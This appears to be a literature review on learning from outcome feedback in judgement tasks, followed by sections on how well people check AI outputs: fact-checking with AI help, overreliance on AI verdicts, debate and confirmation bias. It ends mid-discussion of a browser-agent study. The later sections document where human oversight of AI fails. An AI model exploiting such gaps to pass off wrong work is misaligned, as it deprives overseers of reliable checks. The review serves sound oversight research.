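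Even people who have a good rule may give it up after a few failures. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, cite an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), who gave people a rule that would have been right 70% of the time. People with a financial incentive were more willing to abandon the rule and did worse than people without an incentive.

Learning also depends on which cases have misleading outcomes. In *The Role of Feedback Contingency in Perceptual Category Learning*, Ashby and Vucovich (2016) asked 80 students to sort striped discs into two categories. Each student sorted 600 discs, and a tone after each answer indicated whether it was correct. For some students the best rule used only the width of the stripes, and for others it combined width and angle. In every condition the best rule was right 80% of the time.

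For half of the students, the exceptions to the rule were mostly borderline discs. For the other half, they were a random 20% of the discs, including some that clearly belonged in the other category. In the last 100 trials, 23 of the 40 students with mostly borderline exceptions got at least 70% right, compared with 5 of the 40 with random exceptions. Most students with random exceptions showed no sign of learning. In a second experiment, which had no discs close to the boundary, most people again failed to learn when the exceptions were random.

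Ashby and Vucovich point out that standard models of learning from prediction errors don't seem to predict this harm. One possible explanation is that people expect to be wrong about hard cases but lose faith in a rule when it fails on an easy one. If so, a travel agency that occasionally recorded the wrong result for a plan would do more damage than you would expect from the number of mistakes.

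Noisy feedback may occasionally help by leading people to look at more of the attributes. In two experiments, *Better Learning With More Error* (Little and Lewandowsky, 2009) found that people who received probabilistic feedback noticed correlations between cues, although these correlations did not help them identify the category. Feedback that was always reliable made people concentrate on the relevant cues and miss the correlations.

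### Kind and wicked environments

Early in the twentieth century, a New York doctor became known for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear. The doctor believed the tongue was the best guide and felt each patient's tongue before making a diagnosis. The patients did develop typhoid, because the doctor's hands carried it from one to the next. Every outcome matched the diagnosis, so more experience could only have made the doctor more confident.

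Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, use this story to introduce a distinction between environments. They compare the setting where a person learns with the setting where the person applies what they have learned. If the two match, or differ only by chance, the environment is kind. If they differ systematically, it is wicked. They describe several ways in which this can happen, each of which could affect the travel agency:

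- Some outcomes are missing. The rater hears how approved plans turned out but never learns about rejected ones.
- The cases change. The rater learns from plans for families, and the agency starts to serve business travellers without telling anyone.
- The judgement affects the outcome. Staff take extra care of clients whose plans scored highly, so those trips go well.
- The rater learns about something irrelevant, such as how attractive the plan looks on the page.

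When some outcomes are missing, a rater can fail to see how useful an attribute is. Suppose a company's test scores correlate at 0.5 with job performance among all applicants, and the company hires the top-scoring half. Among the people it hires, the correlation is only about 0.33, assuming both measures are normally distributed. A manager who judges the test by the performance of current employees will underrate it.

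Outcomes can also leave a mistaken belief uncorrected if the rater sees them only for accepted plans. A rater who thinks that airport hotels are always bad will reject every plan that includes one, and so never find out that they suit late arrivals. Denrell and March (2001) call a similar pattern the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after one bad experience and don't discover that it is usually fine. Seeing the outcomes of more accepted plans won't correct the error, so the agency would have to check some of the rejected plans as well.

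Delay also makes it hard to match an outcome to the judgement it should correct. If the rater judges 20 plans each working day and a client comes home six weeks later, the outcome arrives about 600 plans after the judgement. To use the delta rule, the rater needs to know what the plan contained and what score they gave it. Without a record, they may connect the client's complaint with a plan they judged recently. Ben-Artzi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people gave credit to actions outside the period when those actions could have caused the outcome.

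Hogarth and colleagues consider a kind environment necessary for accurate intuition, but they don't claim it is sufficient. In the experiment with striped discs, the exceptions were random, so the environment was kind by their definition, yet most people learned nothing from it.

### How severely errors count

People often learn from feedback how well they did as well as what the right answer was. A student who gets a low mark may have written a bad essay or have a strict teacher. Hogarth and colleagues (1991) examined this ambiguity in five experiments on "exactingness", their term for the severity of the penalty for an error.

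Participants saw a number *W* and chose another number between 1 and 1,000. The correct choice was 20*W* − 1,020, plus a small random amount. In the first four experiments the computer did not show them the correct choice. It gave them points, along with two unexplained numbers that could help someone who worked out what they meant. The formula for the points, which participants did not know, was

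points = 500 − *a* × (error)²

where *a* sets the severity. In the first experiment, 121 people played two rounds of 30 trials with one of three values of *a*.

| Severity (*a*) | Points after an error of 50 | Average error in round two | Inconsistency in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (0.01) | 475 | 150 | 107 |
| Intermediate (0.05) | 375 | 106 | 96 |
| Harsh (0.50) | −750 | 161 | 144 |

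People answered most accurately when the penalties for errors were intermediate. Hogarth and colleagues argue that lenient scoring teaches people little because good and bad answers earn similar points, and that harsh scoring makes nearly every answer look like a failure, so people keep changing their strategy. In the second round, 5% of the people with harsh scoring finished with a positive average score, compared with 68% of those with lenient scoring.

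However, none of the groups did well. Always answering 380, the average correct choice, would have given an average error of about 113. Even after the practice round, the lenient and harsh groups had larger errors than this, and the intermediate group did only slightly better.

Paying people for points helped only when the scoring was lenient. Over both rounds, payment reduced the average error in the lenient group from 211 to 141. In the harsh group, the error was 181 without payment and 199 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, 41 people spent two rounds trying to figure out how the game worked, with instructions not to worry about their score. In a third round with payment, they did about as well as people who had been paid throughout. They could explain the task better but took 54% longer.

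In the last experiment, participants saw the correct choice as well as their points. In the second round, their average error was 40 with lenient scoring and 17 with harsh scoring. The random part of the task made about 16 the lowest possible average error, so 17 was close to the minimum. Harsh penalties no longer made participants less consistent, presumably because they could see how close they had been instead of inferring it from a large negative number.

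The advantage of harsh scoring in that experiment is doubtful. The researchers excluded 11 of the 90 participants as outliers, and 10 of those 11 had harsh scoring. Most of these had rushed through the task and hardly improved. The remaining participants with harsh scoring took longer than those with lenient scoring, and the difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers adjusted for time. The large improvement from seeing the correct choice is more convincing, although it comes from comparing separate experiments. But this task had only one useful attribute, which correlated at 0.99 with the correct answer, so participants faced almost no noise and didn't need to divide credit among attributes.

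## Does outcome feedback restore accuracy?

When people had one useful attribute to learn about and could see the correct choice, their errors fell almost to the minimum. Most raters have more attributes to consider and use them less well. In Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, people reached about 72% of the attainable accuracy (the product G·Rs) with two or three attributes, but only 58% with more than three. To restore accuracy fully, outcome feedback would have to raise the 58% to about 72%. Most researchers have tested only whether outcome feedback improves judgment at all, and their results conflict.

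### Early evidence against outcome feedback

Todd and Hammond's 1965 experiment with circles, chords and pointers was one of the first to raise doubts about outcome feedback. Students who could compare how they used each cue with how it actually related to the number they were judging did better than students who saw only the right answers. Students who received both kinds of feedback did no better than those who had the comparison alone.

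Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) reported a stronger result, which Holzworth summarises. They gave 30 undergraduates either the right answer after every trial, information about how the task worked, or both. They concluded that outcome feedback was unnecessary for improvement and made performance worse.

The experiment is evidence that seeing outcomes can make people less accurate when they already know how the attributes relate to the answer. It doesn't show that outcomes are useless to people who know nothing, because every group received some kind of help. We would also expect the loss of accuracy if people overreact to chance, as in the earlier calculation with the delta rule, because any change to weights that are already right makes them worse.

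In two experiments with 160 undergraduates, Schmitt, Coyle and King (1976) also found that outcome feedback made people less consistent, while task information improved their matching. Schmitt, Coyle and Saari (1977) found that outcome feedback lowered consistency but slightly improved matching. These two effects can cancel out. If matching (G) rises from 0.85 to 0.90 and consistency (Rs) falls from 0.85 to 0.80, their product stays at about 0.72, so a researcher who measured only achievement would see no effect of feedback.

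People seem to become inconsistent because they try to explain random variation. Kuylenstierna and Brehmer (1981) gave 32 high school students a task with one cue, where the best rule was a straight line. According to Holzworth, the students tried complicated rules to account for the chance fluctuations in the answers. Memory aids and an explanation of the task's statistical nature helped them only a little. Connolly and Miklausich (1973) added errors to the feedback and found that the more errors it contained, the worse people did, mainly because they applied their rules less consistently.

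Howson (1977) found that people can also be wrong about whether feedback is helping them. Everyone began with complete instructions about the task. Those who then received feedback with a random element did worse than those who received none, while those who received "calculated" feedback, presumably the answer without the random element, did best. When Howson later withdrew feedback, people became more accurate but thought they had become less accurate. People who switched from no feedback to the random kind became less accurate but thought they had improved. Asking raters whether feedback helps is therefore not a reliable way for a travel agency to judge it.

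### What people do learn from outcomes

Berndt Brehmer's *In one word: Not from experience* (1980) is the best-known version of the pessimistic view. Brehmer argued that, contrary to general belief, nobody had shown that experience improves people's judgements. People look for evidence that confirms their ideas, assume that causes are at work and disregard negative information, so they miss much of what experience could teach them.

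But people do learn something from outcomes. In the experiment where the task's cue weights changed halfway through, the nurses had the cues in the right order of importance within the first 20 trials. They had the new order right by the third block of 20 after the change, which only the outcomes could have revealed. In the related experiment with 57 people, achievement reached about .73, when the best possible was .83. The participants' average weights were .41, .33 and .21, close to the best weights of .50, .33 and .17.

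In Karelaia and Hogarth's summary of the earlier literature, outcome feedback helps in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex, uncertain ones. They credit the first claim to Doherty and colleagues (1988) and the second to Brehmer and to Hoffman, Earle and Slovic (1981). The experiments with nurses and students don't quite fit this division, because they had three cues and an element of chance, but the answer in both was a weighted sum.

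The shape of the relationship between cues and outcome seems to matter at least as much as the number of cues. In a 1987 study by Brehmer, 32 undergraduates quickly learned tasks with straight-line relationships but didn't learn curved ones at all. Hoffman, Earle and Slovic asked 182 people to predict a number from three cues. When the relationships weren't straight lines, they failed to learn them from outcomes on separate trials, even if they could choose which cases to see. These failures show that people can see the right answer many times without working out the rule behind it, although a curved relationship isn't the same as an interaction between cues.

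The same people could learn when the answer was presented differently. Hoffman and colleagues let some participants change the cues continuously while the pitch of a tone rose and fell with the correct value, and these participants learned effectively. They could move one cue and hear the effect at once, which would make it much easier to tell how each cue affected the answer. Computer displays also worked when they showed how the cues related to the correct value and to the learner's own judgments. The equivalent for a travel agency would be a tool that updates a plan's correct score as the rater changes the flight or the hotel.

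Joshua Klayman objected that typical experiments miss an important use of outcomes, which is to discover new attributes. In studies he published in 1988, 36 students learned to predict the behaviour of a computer display that depended on four to six cues, several of which the experimenter hadn't pointed out. Students used outcomes to find these cues. A rater might likewise learn from outcomes that the time of the last train matters, even if they never learn exactly how much weight it deserves. Klayman's students were better at finding the cues when they could design their own experiments, but in a 1987 study by Kamouri, people who chose which business records to retrieve made less accurate predictions than people who saw records in a fixed order.

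### Practice and feedback in the meta-analysis

Karelaia and Hogarth compared the first and last blocks of trials in up to 138 environments. Over an average of about 103 trials, achievement rose from 0.41 to 0.59 and G·Rs rose from 0.51 to 0.71. The gains differed by type of feedback. In the table, each final level is the starting level plus the gain.

| Feedback | Environments | Achievement at the start | Gain | Achievement at the end |
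|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Outcome feedback | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Cognitive feedback | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Task information | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

Some environments combined two kinds of feedback, so they count in more than one row. People with no feedback gained more than people with outcome feedback, and both groups ended at 0.59. However, the group with outcome feedback started higher, and people who start higher usually gain less.

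Karelaia and Hogarth therefore adjusted for the starting level, the number of trials and attributes, redundancy, expertise and several other differences. Task information then added between 0.08 and 0.12 to the gain in G·Rs, depending on the statistical method, but had no detectable effect on the gain in achievement. Outcome feedback and cognitive feedback had no detectable effect on either gain.

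Accuracy improves with practice, but outcome feedback may not be the cause. Suppose the travel agency gives its raters the correct scores for a month, and their achievement rises from 0.42 to 0.50. The raters could have become more consistent without learning more about the attributes. If Re is 0.80 and G stays at 0.70, an increase in consistency from 0.75 to 0.90 would produce the whole gain. Brehmer found this kind of change in a 1979 experiment on using curved rules, where practice reduced the random variation in people's judgements but not their systematic errors. To find out whether the correct scores helped, the agency would have to randomly assign some raters to judge the same plans without seeing those scores.

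The meta-analysis can't replace that experiment. It has only ten environments without feedback, and researchers don't choose feedback at random. When they use meaningless circles and pointers, they have to provide outcomes or task information, because participants would otherwise have no basis for their judgements. With familiar material, such as exam results or baseball teams, participants can make sensible judgements without either. Statistical adjustment removes only the differences that Karelaia and Hogarth recorded.

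Adjusting for the starting level can also hide some of the effect of feedback, because Karelaia and Hogarth measured that level over the first block of trials, when people with outcome feedback were already learning. The nurses, for instance, had the right order of weights by the end of their first block. If feedback works quickly, much of its benefit will look like skill people had from the start. The average gain of 0.18 and the lack of a detectable effect after this adjustment are therefore equally weak evidence about whether outcome feedback works.

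### Experiments that compare types of feedback

Experiments that vary the feedback within a single task give better evidence. *The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties* (Adelman, 1981) compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback, defined broadly to include task information. Sixty undergraduates worked in three conditions that differed in what the task's content suggested about the right weights. When the content gave no clues, cognitive feedback led to higher achievement than outcome feedback, even though the cues predicted the answer perfectly. Randomness in the outcomes therefore can't be the only reason people struggle to learn from them.

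Outcome feedback worked as well as cognitive feedback when the content suggested the correct relationships. Outcomes may help people refine a rule that is already roughly right, or these people may have needed little feedback. Hendrix and Dudycha (1981) found some support for the second explanation when they gave 150 people 200 trials with two meaningfully labelled cues. People performed very well without any feedback, and outcome feedback improved or worsened their performance depending on the measure.

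Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, tried to find out which part of the wider package does the work. They asked 133 undergraduates to predict how many games major league baseball teams would win. A week later the students received one of the following and repeated the task:

- task information
- information about their own use of the cues
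- both of these
- both of these, plus information on how their predictions related to the actual results
- no feedback

Every group given task information predicted better than the group given no feedback. Telling students only how they used the cues didn't help, and none of the additions to task information improved predictions further. Students had similar opinions of the different kinds of feedback, so they apparently couldn't tell which kind worked.

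Balzer, Hammer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 323 students in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (1994). Task information was again the necessary part of the feedback. Showing it as graphs instead of text and numbers made little difference, and neither did adding elaboration. Neither experiment had a group that received only outcomes, so they show that task information improves on no feedback but not that it improves on outcome feedback.

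Task information doesn't always help either. In the 1977 experiment by Schmitt, Coyle and Saari, the cues were highly correlated, and students without task information had better matching than students who received weights, correlations or the product of the two. When cues are correlated, a cue's weight and its correlation with the answer can suggest quite different strategies, as in the earlier example of hotels for a client who wants a bargain. A rater who hears that "price matters" needs to know whether the agency means the weight of price or its correlation with the answer.

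Wigton, Patil and Hoellerich taught medical students to diagnose urinary tract infections from simulated cases (reports from 1984 and 1986, listed by Holzworth). Students who could compare the weights they gave to symptoms and test results with the correct weights learned to diagnose more accurately than students who were told only the outcome. Students told only the outcome improved their weights for the most important symptoms and test results but hardly changed the others. If people rating travel plans learn in the same way, outcome feedback might correct a bad misjudgement about the arrival time but leave many smaller misjudgements uncorrected.

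Tape, Kripal and Wigton (1992) found that medical students estimated the risk of death from heart disease more accurately after practicing with feedback that showed the correct probabilities. The 60 students judged 40 real cases, then 173 simulated ones, then another 40 real ones, based on five risk factors that each patient had or lacked. During the simulated cases, some students received no feedback, some saw the correct probability of death after each case, some compared the weights they gave the risk factors with the correct weights, and some received both kinds of feedback. Students who saw the correct probabilities became much better at telling high-risk from low-risk patients and at setting the general level of their estimates. Students who only compared weights did no better than those without feedback.

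This is one of the clearest successes for outcome feedback, because it involved more than three attributes and included a group without feedback. The feedback was also unusually informative, because students saw the correct answer, such as a 10% risk of death. They would have learned very little about a patient's true risk from seeing that the patient died. Tape and colleagues suggest that precise answers help most when people know how to combine the attributes and the relationships are straightforward, while weights may be more useful in complicated tasks. For a travel agency, a carefully checked score would be closer to this kind of feedback than a complaint from a client whose flight was delayed.

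Lindell (1976) compared outcome feedback with cognitively oriented feedback in several linear tasks of varying complexity. Cognitively oriented feedback was better even in the simpler tasks, and its advantage was largest in the most complex one. This fits the claim that outcome feedback becomes less useful as tasks get harder, but because the tasks were linear, the experiment provides little evidence about interactions between attributes.

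### Numerical cues and binary cues

Additional feedback seems to help much less when each cue has only two possible values. Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, tested this with 972 students at Indiana University. On each of 300 trials, a student saw a square or a triangle made of vertical or horizontal bars and predicted whether an arrow would point left or right. In task A, only the direction of the bars was informative. In task B, the shape was informative too, but the best strategy was still to go by the bars. By my reading of the reported probabilities, always going by the bars would have been right about 82% of the time in task A and 80% in task B.

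Every student saw the correct arrow after each prediction. Some also received a message every 10 or 20 trials. It gave the correct weight of each cue, the student's own weights, both sets of weights, or the percentage of predictions the student had got right. The table shows accuracy over the last 100 trials, averaged across the versions of each message.

| Feedback | Correct in task A | Correct in task B |
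|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 73.6% | 71.1% |
| Outcomes and correct weights | 74.4% | 69.0% |
| Outcomes and own weights | 73.8% | 70.4% |
| Outcomes and both sets of weights | 72.2% | 68.6% |
| Outcomes and percentage correct | 74.4% | 70.6% |

Castellan found no systematic difference in accuracy between the types of message, but the messages with weights made some students slower to settle on the likelier arrow, so Castellan describes their effect as a decrement. Students who saw only outcomes improved from 61% correct in the first 100 trials to 74% in the last 100 in task A, and from 64% to 71% in task B. The link between bars and arrows was arbitrary, so a student who never saw an outcome could only have guessed. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn a simple task from outcomes, and that these additional messages didn't help.

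*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) offers an explanation for the contrast with numerical cues. Its three experiments examined "cue polarity", meaning which value of a cue points to which outcome. Additional feedback improved judgements with binary cues if it helped people to work out the polarity.

With numerical cues, raters can usually tell easily whether a higher value should raise or lower the score. A rater who learns that hotel quality has a large positive weight knows that better hotels deserve higher scores. But Castellan's messages gave each cue a weight, such as .640, on a scale that the instructions said ran from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). A student could therefore learn that the direction of the bars mattered without learning whether vertical bars meant left or right.

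Participants in the later experiments apparently used polarity to add up the evidence from the cues, even though the task wasn't linear. That can work well when each attribute usually has the same effect, good or bad. But the airport hotel in the Lisbon example has no fixed polarity, because its effect depends on the flight. Telling a rater that airport hotels are "generally bad" might raise their accuracy on most plans but make them more likely to reject the right hotel for a midnight arrival.

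### Feedback on performance in general

Cue-learning experiments are a small part of the research on feedback. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who didn't. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations, so a typical person with feedback did better than about 66% of those without it. But in more than a third of the comparisons, people with feedback did worse.

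The benefit of feedback averaged about 0.55 standard deviations for the simplest tasks and 0.03 for the most complex. This agrees with the pessimistic view that outcome feedback does little for complex judgement, but Kluger and DeNisi didn't count interacting attributes. They also included performance feedback of every kind, such as praise and comparisons with other people, on tasks that ranged from memory tests to physical exercises. Their overall average of 0.41 is therefore a poor estimate of what a rater would gain from seeing correct answers.

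Feedback can also make people try harder without teaching them anything. Johnson (1990), in *The Effects of Outcome and Process Feedback on Performance*, explains that researchers can separate motivation from learning by withdrawing the feedback and testing people again, because only improvement that came from learning should last. In Johnson's study, 54 students used a simulation of the Space Shuttle's robotic arm. Process feedback helped during training, but every group received some feedback, so the study can't show whether outcome feedback was better than none.

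### Learning interactions from outcomes

People can learn some interactions from outcomes alone. Edgell and Castellan (1973) asked 198 undergraduates to predict an event from two yes-or-no attributes. Holzworth reports that the students learned to use the combination even when neither attribute was informative by itself. In that case, the event follows a small parity rule with some randomness added. Mellers (1980) trained 94 people on pairs of numbers. They learned an additive, linear rule much sooner than other rules, but their judgements eventually reflected non-additive rules too.

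Additive rules aren't always easier to learn. Koh (1993) found that people learned to combine a line's length and angle more easily when the rule multiplied them than when it added them, although only 15 students took part across three experiments.

Interactions that reverse an attribute's effect, like the one between the flight and the hotel, are harder to learn. In experiments for a 1981 dissertation, Colin Camerer found that people could learn them but applied them inconsistently, which made their judgments less accurate. Meaningful labels were crucial for learning. A rater who sees "lands at 00:30" and "hotel beside the airport" has a reason to suspect an interaction. If the same facts are labeled "A = 1" and "B = 1", the rater has to find the interaction among all the other possibilities.

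Edgell (1980) found that 176 undergraduates given three yes-or-no attributes made some use of both the overall pattern and the smaller patterns within it. They relied more on the simpler patterns, and most on single attributes. The order of training also mattered in a 1983 experiment by Edgell. One group spent 120 trials on a task where only a single attribute was informative, before a combination began to matter. They learned to use the combination, but less than people for whom it had mattered from the start. Introducing it after 40 trials impaired learning as much as introducing it after 200. So although practice on single attributes helped people learn additive tasks in Mi and Summerfield's experiments, it may make interactions harder to learn later.

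The evidence that outcome feedback helps is therefore strongest for tasks with a few attributes that each consistently raise or lower the outcome, especially when chance has little effect on the feedback. Tape and colleagues also found that it helped with five attributes that had straightforward relationships to the outcome. People can learn two-way interactions, and to some extent three-way ones, over many trials. But none of these studies shows that outcome feedback restores the accuracy people would have had without the interactions. The results for curved relationships are mostly negative, and there is almost no evidence on four or more interacting attributes.

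A direct test would vary both how many attributes interact and whether people see the outcomes. Lindell varied complexity, but only in linear tasks. Edgell varied the patterns, but every participant saw the outcomes. Tape and colleagues included a group without feedback, but used only one task. Few studies vary both factors together, so researchers can't yet say whether outcome feedback recovers more or less of the lost accuracy as more attributes interact.

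Such an experiment would have to be large. For the same total number of participants, a difference between two feedback effects is twice as uncertain as a single effect, so measuring it equally well takes four times as many people. The average group size in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis was 19. With four groups of that size, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference only if it were about 1.3 standard deviations, roughly three times the average effect that Kluger and DeNisi found for feedback of any kind.

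## How accurately people judge complex AI outputs

In a cue-learning experiment, the researcher chooses and labels the attributes, but someone who rates an AI system's answer usually gets a block of text and has to work out what to check. Researchers can measure how well people do this only if they already know the correct verdict on each output, so most of the evidence comes from factual claims, exam-style questions and small computer tasks.

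### Fact-checking one sentence at a time

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate. Three raters trained in fact-checking had judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. The participants were online workers who did not have that training but could search the web.

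Working alone, 475 people judged whether sentences were true or false, and they were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had five or six ratings on average, and the majority verdict was right for 80.6% of sentences. These percentages depend on the mix of true and false sentences, so we can't compare them directly with achievement in cue experiments.

An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, explains whether they support each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence by the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict.

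On the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human verdict for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, higher than for people or the AI alone.

The gain is about 30 more correct verdicts out of 1,918. It might be slightly smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. The rule also works only if low confidence indicates a likely mistake. An AI system with good overall accuracy may still need a lot of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's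 work and 29.6% of the other's.

### What an assistant should show the rater

This rule sends people the sentences on which the AI's advice is least reliable. To find out whether the advice could still help, Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 raters. One group saw none of the fact-checker's output, and the other nine saw different parts of it. The table shows how often individual raters in five of the groups were right about the 280 sentences.

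| What raters saw | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% |
| Two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% |

Only the quotations shown without reasoning or a verdict produced a statistically reliable improvement over no assistance. Separating the sentences the AI got right from those it got wrong helps explain why.

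When the AI was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters, judging about 45% of sentences correctly (inferred from their overall score), compared with 61.5%. Because of this overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer or advice when it is wrong, their overall accuracy was close to that of unassisted raters.

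Raters who saw the quotations without the reasoning or verdict were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. They benefited from the AI's research without suffering from its mistakes. A quotation gives raters another attribute to consider, but no verdict to accept without thinking.

The opposing arguments didn't cause overreliance, but they didn't help either. Raters may have ignored them, since this condition had twice as much text as any other. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate as an oversight method.

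Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations, so that they could use majority verdicts. These were right for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and using them raised the combined accuracy of people and AI from 89.3% to 91.3%. But some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the increase.

Practice seems to matter. In a later round with the same pool of raters, people working alone judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. The quotations no longer helped. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Some raters had also worked on other fact-checking projects, and better raters may have been more likely to return, so practice may not explain the whole rise. Still, an agency can't test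 an assistant once on new raters and assume that it will keep helping them.

### Paying raters for accuracy

Jain and colleagues tested whether raters accept bad advice because checking it isn't worth their time. They offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were right. The bonus did not reduce overreliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. It also made no statistically reliable difference to accuracy on the difficult sentences for the other two groups, which was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it among unassisted raters, and 72.4% with it and 73.3% without it among raters who saw quotations.

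On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unassisted raters were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus and 61.4% without it. But the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049), and the researchers made many comparisons.

Performance pay also made no meaningful difference in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people checked and corrected labels suggested by an AI. Attitudes towards AI mattered more. People with a more negative view changed more labels, including some that were already right, but were more accurate overall. This scepticism would be less useful if the AI made fewer mistakes.

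### Questions beyond the rater's knowledge

The fact-checkers judged single sentences, many of them about everyday subjects. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used questions that would be hard for anyone without specialist knowledge, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The AI's initial answer was right for three out of four questions, so someone who always accepted it would have scored 75%. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

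In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. For each one, they gave an answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 (an early OpenAI model), and then answered again. They couldn't use the web. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still significantly below 75%.

Half of the participants read an AI-generated argument for each answer before the conversation started. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no reliable overall benefit. In an exploratory analysis, those who had read the arguments did better on questions the AI had initially got wrong. Telling participants about a possible bonus had no effect, but the bonus did not directly reward their accuracy. It depended on whether GPT-3.5 would answer similar questions much better after imitating the way the participant had questioned it.

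Each of the 192 participants had one question for which the AI's initial answer was wrong, and 72 got it right anyway. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations and found that the AI had switched to the correct answer in 20. In another 40, participants had drawn out contradictions, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. These methods would be much less effective with an AI system that was consistently wrong.

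The second experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they gave an initial probability for each answer, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, a later model, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received AI-generated suggestions for what to look up.

Average accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the suggestions did significantly worse. There was no such difference in the second wave of 39 people, who had better instructions and earned $15 for each correct answer. The suggestions may have been part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

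After hours of research, people in both groups were about as accurate as if they had accepted every AI answer. Ten other people who researched the questions without AI also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored below 60%. This group was small, and the experimenters didn't assign people to it at random, so it mainly shows how much people can differ in accuracy.

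Most worryingly, people were more confident in the AI's answer after researching it online than they had been after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose more over the whole exercise when the AI was right, so they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. But paying people for correct answers in the second wave didn't stop them from becoming more confident in the AI's wrong ones.

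Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest people became more confident in an answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. A rater could make the same mistake with the Lisbon plan by confirming the fare, the dates and the hotel's price, then feeling sure of the plan without checking the last train. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because some online sources may have been misleading. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed a large group who did the same research before seeing the AI's answer.

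### An earlier success and a simple strategy

These results contrast with a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted an AI model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that part of this success may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest.

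Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 65%. An AI model scores 75%, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the AI's answers to the others, they will score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75, or 82.5%. They outperform the AI without having to judge whether any of its answers is right. But this strategy gives them no advantage over a later model that answers correctly every question they know.

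The conversations are consistent with this explanation. On factual questions, people who got the right answer sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who got the wrong one. In a second dataset, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had succeeded mainly by cross-examining the AI, we might expect those who got the right answer to have sent more messages. However, people probably also send more messages about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. The strategy also doesn't explain why people with AI help did well on Bowman's reading comprehension questions, where the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

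### Length, requirements and hidden errors

None of these experiments varied the complexity of the AI outputs. Some studies from 2026 come closer, but they vary other things at the same time.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), Friedman, Wang and colleagues asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI answers to critical-thinking questions. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and seven contained an error. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant judged an answer correctly.

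| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer wrong | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| AI answer right | 71% | 81% | 80% |

The apparent advantage of medium-length answers is uncertain because there were seven wrong answers spread over three lengths, so one or two unusually easy items could have produced it. The type of error is more informative because the researchers changed only the AI's conclusion and left its reasoning intact, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the two. Yet people missed nearly half of the errors in medium-length answers and about 70% or more in the others. Some noticed that the conclusion contradicted the reasoning, but many accepted it.

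The outputs that most resemble a travel plan are in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which studied people supervising an AI agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, 12 employees of a technology company each gave the agent several tasks. One was to calculate how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the twelve final answers were wrong.

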